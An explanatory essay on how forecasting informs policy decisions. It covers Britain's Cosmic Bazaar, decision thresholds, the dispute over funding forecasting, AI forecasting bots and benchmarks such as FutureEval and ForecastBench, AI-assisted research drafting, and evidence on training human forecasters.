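The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 of them forecast regularly. Unlike most of the American systems, it was unclassified, so officials could log in from home. Users were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could challenge an ambassador.

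One question did affect what analysts worked on. In October 2020 the platform asked about Mozambique, and the answers suggested that the danger from jihadists was greater than officials had thought. This prompted other people in government to look more closely. The Economist reports that the warning proved correct, but not whether Britain then changed its policy on Mozambique. The platform's findings were also "trickling into" teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism. That phrase suggests that people were reading the findings, but it is too vague to show more.

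By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), the American platform that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The two platforms agreed to ask their forecasters identical questions about AI and other technologies and compare the answers. In August 2024, more than four years after Cosmic Bazaar's launch, the Cabinet Office (2024) sought a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions" in government analysis, so British officials still wanted such forecasts.

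Part of the reason may be that Cosmic Bazaar was run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose job is to raise the standard of analysis across government. No one in an equivalent role ran the American market for long.

### When a forecast can change a decision

One of the American interviewees argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Whether that's right depends on the costs. Suppose an action costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, which otherwise happens with probability *p*. Not acting costs *pL* on average, so acting is worthwhile if

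*p* > *C*/*L*

If an action costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 10%. An official whose estimate falls from 30% to 20% should still act, so the new forecast doesn't change the decision. A smaller revision, from 12% to 8%, would change the decision from acting to not acting because it crosses the 10% threshold.

The gain from reversing a decision depends on how far the new estimate is from the threshold. The table assumes that the new estimate is correct.

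| Old estimate | New estimate | Best choice | Gain from the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | Act both times | 0 |
| 12% | 8% | Act, then don't | 2 |
| 30% | 2% | Act, then don't | 8 |
| 5% | 40% | Don't act, then act | 30 |

At 8%, for example, not acting has an expected cost of 8, which is 2 less than the cost of acting, 10. A decision is easy to change when the probability is near the threshold, but the best choice is then only slightly better than the alternative.

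An official can also work out what a forecast is worth before ordering it. Suppose acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. The current estimate of the chance of that loss is 12%, and new research is equally likely to lower it to 8% or raise it to 16%. Without the research, the official acts and pays 10. With it, the official either doesn't act at 8%, for an expected loss of 8, or acts at 16% and pays 10. The average is 9, so the research is worth at most 1. If the current estimate were 30% and the research could only move it to 20% or 40%, the official would act either way, so the research would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was.

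The interviewee is right when the threshold is 10% and wrong when it is 30%. Officials rarely write their thresholds down, and the costs are often in dispute, so forecasters have to guess which questions matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticizes earlier intelligence tournaments for choosing questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were relevant to policy. It recommends involving decision-makers in writing the questions. A forecaster could start by asking an official, "What probability would make you change your mind?" If the official can't name one, the forecast probably won't affect the decision.

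### Conditional forecasts, reasons and deadlines

The simple threshold assumes that the action removes the whole risk, which is rarely true. Let *p*₀ be the chance of the loss without the action and *p*₁ the chance with it. Acting is then worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

If a safeguard costs 10 and lowers the chance of a loss of 100 from 30% to 25%, it prevents an average loss of only 5. The official therefore shouldn't buy it, even though the risk is three times the original threshold. Knowing only the 30% forecast, the official would have had reason to buy it. Officials need conditional forecasts for this reason, in this case one with the safeguard and one without. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find this kind the most helpful. The calculation works only if the safeguard is the sole reason the two forecasts differ.

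Conditional forecasts can also connect a broad worry to something forecasters can score. Policymakers ask questions like "Will China become more aggressive?", which are too vague to score. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, told The Economist that forecasters can instead estimate the chance that China would seize an island in the South China Sea by a given date if it were becoming more aggressive, and the chance if it weren't.

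With invented numbers, suppose the first chance is 30% and the second 5%, and an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. If China seizes an island, that belief should rise to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

The official learns in advance how much such an event should count, though the result still depends on the initial 20%. CSET used this approach on Foretell, its forecasting platform, to study technological competition between the US and China. In 2021 nobody yet knew how well it would work.

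Officials want reasons as well as numbers. According to Rieber, an official who hears that the chance of war is 70% rather than 30% needs to know what raised it. If the forecast depends on troop movements, the official can check whether the troops are still moving or ask what would make them withdraw. An official who has only the number can do neither, and will find it hard to defend in a meeting with people who disagree. One of the 25 American interviewees said that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them. Others wanted to know who the forecasters were and how well they had done before.

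The founder of Cultivate Labs now puts forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few plausible futures, because he finds that senior people don't think in precise percentages. Officials are more likely to consider a forecast presented this way, but they can also more easily remember the scenario and forget the probability, so the brief still needs to state the probability clearly.

Timing can matter as much as content. The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, says a typical official has 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In early 2026 it gave people its forecasts for five AI scenarios and asked them to write advice to a named political leader, using a four-page template like those officials use. It received 29 entries and planned to help the best authors reach decision-makers.

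The competition's organiser argues that AI researchers put too much effort into drawing attention to problems and too little into drafting the options a minister will choose between. That fits the chip case, where the policy was ready before the opportunity arrived. But a finished draft is of little use if nobody in government wants to solve the problem yet, and the earlier, less direct work is meant to create that interest.

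### The 2026 dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year, argued in 2026 that effective altruist funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. The Forecasting Research Institute had received tens of millions, and several platforms and training organisations had received millions each. He could name results from other causes, such as hens freed from cages, lives saved by malaria nets and AI bills that had passed or almost passed, but no important decisions that forecasts had clearly improved.

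Abramovitch accepts that it can make sense to fund a long shot, but thinks funders should stop if it doesn't work. He suspects they have kept funding forecasting because it is part of their community's culture, is fun, and feels productive. He also thinks that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, and much less to platforms and tools.

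Rosenberg agreed with many of the concerns. He wrote that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" he had for it, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. But he argued that much of the influence is confidential. He said his institute has advised senior US national security decision-makers and AI companies, and that its funders have seen details he can't publish. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and groups that publish data for everyone, such as GovAI, CSET and Epoch AI, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure.

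The comparison is fair, and it weakens Abramovitch's examples somewhat. Nobody can count the effects of a survey of economists the way a charity counts malaria nets. But the comparison only partly helps Rosenberg, because there is a public case of CSET's work changing a decision. CSET published its first brief on chipmaking equipment less than three years before the export controls, and Rosenberg's institute has already been running for a little over three years. CSET is an unusually successful think tank, though, and most details of its case became public only after officials had left government and talked to reporters.

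Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for missing evidence, since an agency may not want to reveal what it is worried about, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The funders who have seen the private cases aren't neutral judges, because they chose to make the grants. Another researcher in the debate, who helps run a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, offered to describe confidential cases privately to an outside observer. An independent reviewer could examine such cases across the whole field and ask the officials involved what they had planned to do before they saw the forecast.

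The founder of Cultivate Labs argued that funders have paid for more accuracy and more platforms when the main obstacle is that leaders ignore inconvenient forecasts. He would rather fund research on the few organisations that do use forecasts, and on ways for leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will affect a decision. The record of the American intelligence market supports his view, since more accurate forecasts wouldn't have given the market an owner or an interested reader.

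Several participants noticed that most of Rosenberg's examples concerned AI. One argued that the work of Rosenberg's institute should therefore be judged against other spending on AI safety, which is a higher standard than other forecasting projects. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He wants funders to treat measuring AI as its own area, alongside governance and technical safety research.

On the public evidence, Abramovitch is right that nobody has shown the $100 million was well spent. His case is strongest against general-purpose platforms, which have had the most time and money to produce a clear example of a forecast changing a decision. It is weaker against research for a particular decision-maker, where the benchmark case is a small but plausible success. The evidence also doesn't show that forecasting had no effect, because hardly anyone has recorded what decision-makers intended to do before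 they saw a forecast. Funders could require new grantees to record this, and put more of their money into questions that a named official, company or grantmaker has asked.

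## AI systems as forecasters and research assistants

Until recently, an official who wanted a careful forecast on their own question had to pay people to make it. The blogger Scott Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In July 2026, he described a much cheaper option in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that colds in the US would become half as common by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7% and a list of 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

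Nobody will know until 2040 whether those answers were accurate, and the two AI systems may agree partly because they read the same pages. But for questions that resolve within a few months, there is now good evidence that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

### How an AI forecaster works

A forecasting bot is usually an ordinary language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes it through the steps of making a forecast. The bot starts by searching, because the model's training data doesn't cover events after a cutoff date. The system from Cassi, one of the leading companies, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites a live test in which removing search made a bot's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

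The model also needs a starting point, such as the status quo or a base rate. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that all use the same prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also says that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. Builders of more elaborate bots often add an explicit base rate. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 prizewinners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half.

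A model can give different answers to the same question, so the scaffold runs it several times. Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts per question, and prizewinners' bots averaged about 28 model calls across research, forecasting and criticism. The scaffold then pools the forecasts, often by taking the median, though Cassi has another model read the reasoning and produce the final forecast. Pooling helps most when the forecasts have different errors, so some builders combine models from different companies.

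Many builders then recalibrate the result, using the bot's record on resolved questions. The usual method, Platt scaling, turns a forecast *p* into a corrected forecast *p*′:

log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The builder picks the *a* and *b* that would have worked best on past questions. Suppose a bot's forecasts have been too close to 50%, and the best fit is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5. The correction changes a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, to odds of 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on average.

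Some builders also cap extreme forecasts. Metaculus's scores depend on 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so confident mistakes lower a score sharply. A bot that misreads a question and gives 0.1% to something that then happens loses about 300 points more than a bot that never goes below 2%. When the bot is right, the cap lowers its score by only about 2 points. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score if its most confident forecasts are wrong more than about once in 160 times.

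Much of the evidence for these techniques comes from surveys of a few dozen bot makers, and those who calculate base rates may also be more careful in other ways. The choice of model seems to matter more than any single technique. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. That roughly fits Alexander's estimate that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

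### FutureEval: bots against professionals

The best comparison between AI and human forecasters comes from FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots took part in early 2026, with 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

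Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the pooled forecasts of the professionals. It picked the bots by their results on questions the professionals hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. When a yes-or-no question resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

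| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots would score −20.03 if the professionals gave a 70% chance to everything that happened and the bots gave 57%. At 69.8%, the bots would score −0.26.

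*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The teams may still differ in skill, since the interval in the table, a rough calculation from that p-value, includes differences of about six points in either direction. But it rules out anything like the 20-point deficit of a year earlier.

The best individual professionals still have a slight edge over the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling the forecasts of all 274 summer bots didn't help. The pool scored −12.08, presumably because the weak bots made the combined forecast worse.

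FutureEval has some limits as a comparison of human and AI forecasters. The professionals can use AI tools, and the bots may have slightly fresher news than a professional who answers on the first day and doesn't return. Metaculus also doesn't require bots in these tournaments to update their forecasts, although much of a forecaster's normal work is noticing that something has changed.

Results elsewhere on the platform are similar. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks they are close. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament designed mainly for people.

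### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, poses 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

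The institute's index gives 50 to someone who answers 50% every time and 100 to someone who is always certain and always right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. He notes that all three are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied about a week after the announcement with *Not So Fast*. It objects most strongly to the human side of the comparison, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new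 round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

This is a good reason not to rely on ForecastBench alone, but it doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the AI systems and the professionals answer the same questions at the same time and the professionals can talk to each other. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date, and noted that the professionals had won every time by a large margin. About six weeks later, Metaculus published the spring result, in which the professionals' lead had almost disappeared.

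Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or just copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, and the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that repeating the price would score about 70.9 on the market questions. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Only these two of the 527 entries came close to showing they could beat the market, and 442 did significantly worse than it.

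Copying the market price therefore looks like a serious problem for most entries, but a smaller one for the best system. It matters a lot to an analyst whose question has no market, because there is no price to copy. The institute's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models couldn't search for news, so a full forecasting system should do better, but the market questions don't show by how much.

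Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast interest-rate decisions as well as the market but no better. The system's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though it is describing its own product.

### Leaked answers in backtests

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often test bots on past ones, a method known as backtesting. The bot has to answer as if it were still, say, March 2025. But the outcome may be in its model's training data, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't work well. One experiment covered by *AI Forecasting in 2026* found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcomes and models that hadn't been trained on them. Searches can leak answers too, because web pages change after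 publication and search engines often get their dates wrong.

Even a few leaked answers can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. In one backtest, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A bot that only matched the superforecasters' skill but found the answers to 3% of the questions would also score 0.108. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and a bot may read many results for each question. An earlier claim that a bot had beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

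Backtests are useful for comparing two versions of the same bot, as long as the cutoff date is strict, but they are weak evidence that a bot can beat people. FutureEval and ForecastBench use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a bot can't have already seen the answers.

### Questions the tests leave out

Neither test provides much evidence about conditional forecasts, the kind officials often need most. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI had probably improved but was still worse than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person, and expected better data within a few months.

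Estimating what a policy would cause is harder still, because governments tend to adopt policies in response to events that also affect the outcome. AI might eventually have an advantage. Ten yes-or-no background factors, such as whether there is a war or a recession, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast all of them with and without a policy, but an AI system could do it for little money, and an analyst could then compare cases that differ only in the policy. That would help only if the individual forecasts were good, and Alexander knows of no studies that have tested it. The institute plans to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

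The tests also leave out long-range questions, since FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". The instruction to lean towards the status quo is good advice for these short-range questions, but it could make forecasts about the 2040s worse.

The advice to start from the trend, which applies to bots as much as to people, may already be bad for questions about AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is an unusual case.

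Very unlikely events are another gap. A bot that never gives a probability below 2% loses few points in a tournament, but it can't distinguish a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one. For a catastrophe, that difference could decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. An agency could remove the 2% limit, but it would then rely on probabilities that hardly anyone has tested.

Someone also has to choose the questions. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like what its clients ask. FutureEval's questions, one of which was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, are closer to policy work. But in both tests the bots receive a finished question with resolution criteria. An official is more likely to start with a worry about whether the testing centre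 has enough money, and turning that into a question a bot can forecast requires knowing what decision the forecast will inform.

AI can help with some of this. Good Judgment uses it to generate questions, which people then review. FutureSearch's system also flagged a flaw in Alexander's question, warning that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to confirm that they had halved.

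### How RAND drafted a report with AI

Besides forecasting, much of an analyst's work is reading and writing. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is a useful test of how much of that work AI can do, because Sarma and colleagues explain how they produced it. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later to Claude Opus 4.5. The models drafted summaries of the literature, mostly from what they had learned in training. The researchers checked the drafts, added recent publications and asked for revisions, often dozens of times. Finally, each co-author separately checked every reference.

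They found three kinds of recurring error:

- **Citations:** wrong years, misattributed quotations, references to the wrong version of a paper, and papers that didn't exist.
- **Facts:** outdated information, separate concepts treated as one, and claims stated more confidently than in the source.
- **Structure:** repeated points, inconsistent terms and unsupported claims.

A checker can catch an invented paper fairly easily, by searching for it and finding nothing. An overstated claim is harder to catch because the source exists and makes a similar claim, so the checker has to read it. The published review describes high-level machine intelligence in two incompatible ways. The team reported finding this kind of error in the drafts, though a person could also have made it.

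Sarma and colleagues say that working this way let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous review faster. That is plausible, but they didn't record how long the checking took or compare the result with a review written by people. They also expect newer systems to do much of the drafting and revising on their own, so the error rates from late 2025 may be out of date. An organisation publishing a report still has to know whether its references are real.

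### Judging what is worth researching

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can choose which of many possible AI safety research projects to pursue. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, a model had to identify which proposal the researchers preferred.

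The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests, scored close to 50%. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

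Fable 5 seems to do worse when both proposals answer the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly they answer it. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but the result matters to funders because they compare proposals on the same topic when they run a call for proposals.

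People aren't especially good at this either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs selected because people agreed about them. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers published in 2026. The models identified the right topics and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers took. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, thought the AI ones were nearly as well presented as the human papers but much less likely to succeed. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they probably weren't good ideas that people had overlooked.

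AI does better at research when a computer can check the results. Anthropic built agents that each try to fix one known fault in a small model. An agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, measures the result on a benchmark and tries again. The best of these methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Strategic analysis rarely offers such fast, automatic feedback. For example, no benchmark can show within half an hour whether a new export control was a good idea.

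### What an analyst can hand over

| Task | Who does it best now | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a clear question a few months ahead | The best AI systems and the best human teams, about equally | Strong: a live test on shared questions, with some support from ForecastBench |
| Finding sources and writing a first draft | AI, with people directing it | Moderate: RAND's account, with no comparison group |
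| Checking references and claims | People, with AI help | Moderate: also RAND's account, and based on older models |
| Conditional and causal forecasts | Probably top superforecasters | Weak: one test from about a year ago, and expert opinion |
| Choosing between research projects | Probably experienced researchers | Weak: one small test of judging proposals, with some support from a larger test of writing them |
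| Finding the question behind an official's worry | People | Very weak: neither forecasting test covers it |

The fall in price may change the analyst's job more than the gain in accuracy does. At $8 a forecast, an analyst can afford to ask about things that have only a small chance of changing a decision. An agency could put the same 100 questions to a bot every week for about $42,000 a year, and have someone investigate whenever an answer moved sharply. The top prizewinners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 a question, which would cut the annual bill to around $7,000. Weekly forecasts would suit adaptive plans, which governments find hard to keep up because someone has to watch for warning signs between reviews.

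AI speeds up drafting more than checking. If a model can draft ten reviews in the time it used to take to write one, but someone still needs a day to verify each, the organisation either publishes fewer than it could or checks them less carefully. Checking less carefully is tempting because readers can't easily see the remaining errors.

Even when AI does a task well, an agency that hands it over can also lose the benefit of thinking it through. Harford argues that forecasting and scenario exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. He compares relying on an AI forecast to having a chatbot write an essay, since the user misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. An official who spends two hours in a crisis exercise may discover that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, which the official could miss by only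 reading a forecast that accurately put the chance of that crisis at 12%.

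## Skills, hiring and ways into the work

People can learn part of this work quickly. A course of less than an hour makes volunteers measurably better at forecasting political events, and the benefit lasts for months. Researchers have tested few other claims about skills in this field as carefully. Most advice on what to study, where to apply and how to choose research questions is the informed opinion of people who do the work or hire for it.

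### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The Good Judgment Project, which won the American intelligence agencies' forecasting competition, ran experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when participants forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, so they weren't typical members of the public.

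In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. People took a 45-minute course on probability, a 45-minute course on imagining different scenarios, or no course. The probability course taught people to start from a base rate, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. People then made forecasts in online teams of up to 25, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts without discussing them, or alone without seeing them. Both courses improved accuracy. Teams were the most accurate, followed by people who could see others' forecasts, then those who could not.

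In the second year the researchers kept the probability course and put slightly more than 200 people in each of four groups. They also put the 60 best performers from the first year, about the top 2%, in five elite teams of 12 and called these people superforecasters.

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
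| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These are Brier scores on the original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, they are double those on the scale used so far, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. In the middle two weeks, training alone reduced the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%.

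The superforecasters' error score was about half that of untrained people working alone, but this doesn't measure the effect of elite teams, because the researchers had chosen these people for their results and then given them unusually able teammates. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they instead kept up their accuracy for two years in a row. That is good evidence of skill, although help from teammates could have hidden some decline.

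Training also improved forecasts in each of the four years covered by *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which compared trained and untrained groups of roughly 100 to 200 people each year. Brier scores improved by 10–12% in the first two years and 6–7% in the last two. The comparison included only people who attempted more than 30 questions, so the results apply to those who kept forecasting.

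Chang and colleagues also looked at what good forecasters had in common. Numeracy predicted accuracy every year, as did a test of whether people resist answers that are intuitive but wrong. Having taken part in an earlier year didn't help by itself, but people who updated their forecasts more often did better. Grit and open-minded thinking weren't reliable predictors, although *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 forecasters in the first two years, counts open-mindedness among the main ones. All of Chang and colleagues' factors together, including training, explained only 10–20% of the variation in accuracy, so an employer would probably learn more from a candidate's forecasting record than from an aptitude test.

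A good method can still do badly on a particular question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

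### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes people better forecasters. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online each made six numerical forecasts, such as how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant that was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

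People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the deliberately bad one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on that comparison. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers did this calculation after seeing the data.

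The trial compares a strong assistant that gives numbers with a weak one that doesn't, so it can't show how much people gain over working without AI. It also used only six questions, and the models are now three years old. When asked directly, the bad assistant overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, yet on average people with access to it did better than the control group. They may have ignored its worst answers, or its numbers may have been better than their own guesses on other questions.

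How forecasters use an AI assistant may matter a lot for their accuracy. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in Berkeley with 77 people and 30 questions from a live prediction market. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, people without AI averaged 0.147 and the AI models alone averaged 0.055. Of those with access to AI, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 0.104. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% to everything. Another nine worked through the questions with it, challenging its reasoning and their own, and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

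Ming sorted people into these groups by how they had worked, so the pilot doesn't show that the best group's method caused its success. That group also scored higher on reasoning tests, curiosity and intellectual humility. Groups of nine are too small to support firm advice, but an employer could reasonably ask candidates to forecast with an AI system and explain where they disagreed with it.

### How far this carries over to AI

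The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and many were about whether a leader would fall or a conflict would break out before a deadline. Expecting little change often works for such questions, but it can lead forecasters to underestimate a fast-improving AI benchmark. This may be why superforecasters predicted AI results less accurately than experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

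Superforecasters came closer than experts when predicting how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Half the novices could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025.

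| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest, with biosecurity experts in between. With so few forecasters, the differences weren't statistically significant, but this order held in more than 75% of the reruns that tested how much it depended on chance.

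Superforecasters tend to expect less change, which may explain both results. This tendency hurt them when AI scores rose quickly and helped them when AI made no measurable difference in a laboratory. Learning to use base rates, update forecasts and state clear probabilities is worthwhile for AI questions too. But someone forecasting AI also needs to know which quantities are growing quickly and how much difference a higher test score makes in practice, and a strong record in forecasting geopolitics doesn't show that a candidate knows either.

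### Pooling several forecasts

Analysts often have several forecasts of the same event and need a single number. Suppose three people say 10%, 20% and 50%. The average is about 27%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

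The three forecasts have odds of 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Their product is 1/36, and the cube root of that is about 0.303. Converting back to a probability gives 0.303/1.303, or about 23%.

The two methods differ more when a forecast is extreme. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 10%, the average falls only from 27% to 23%, while the geometric method falls from 23% to 6%. The larger drop is useful if that person has seen strong evidence that the others lack, but it's a serious error if they mistyped or are badly overconfident. Under the geometric method, a single forecast of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%, whatever everyone else thought.

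The geometric mean of odds is a good default when each person has considered all the evidence they have and none is wildly overconfident. The median, 20% in this example, is safer when some forecasts may be mistakes.

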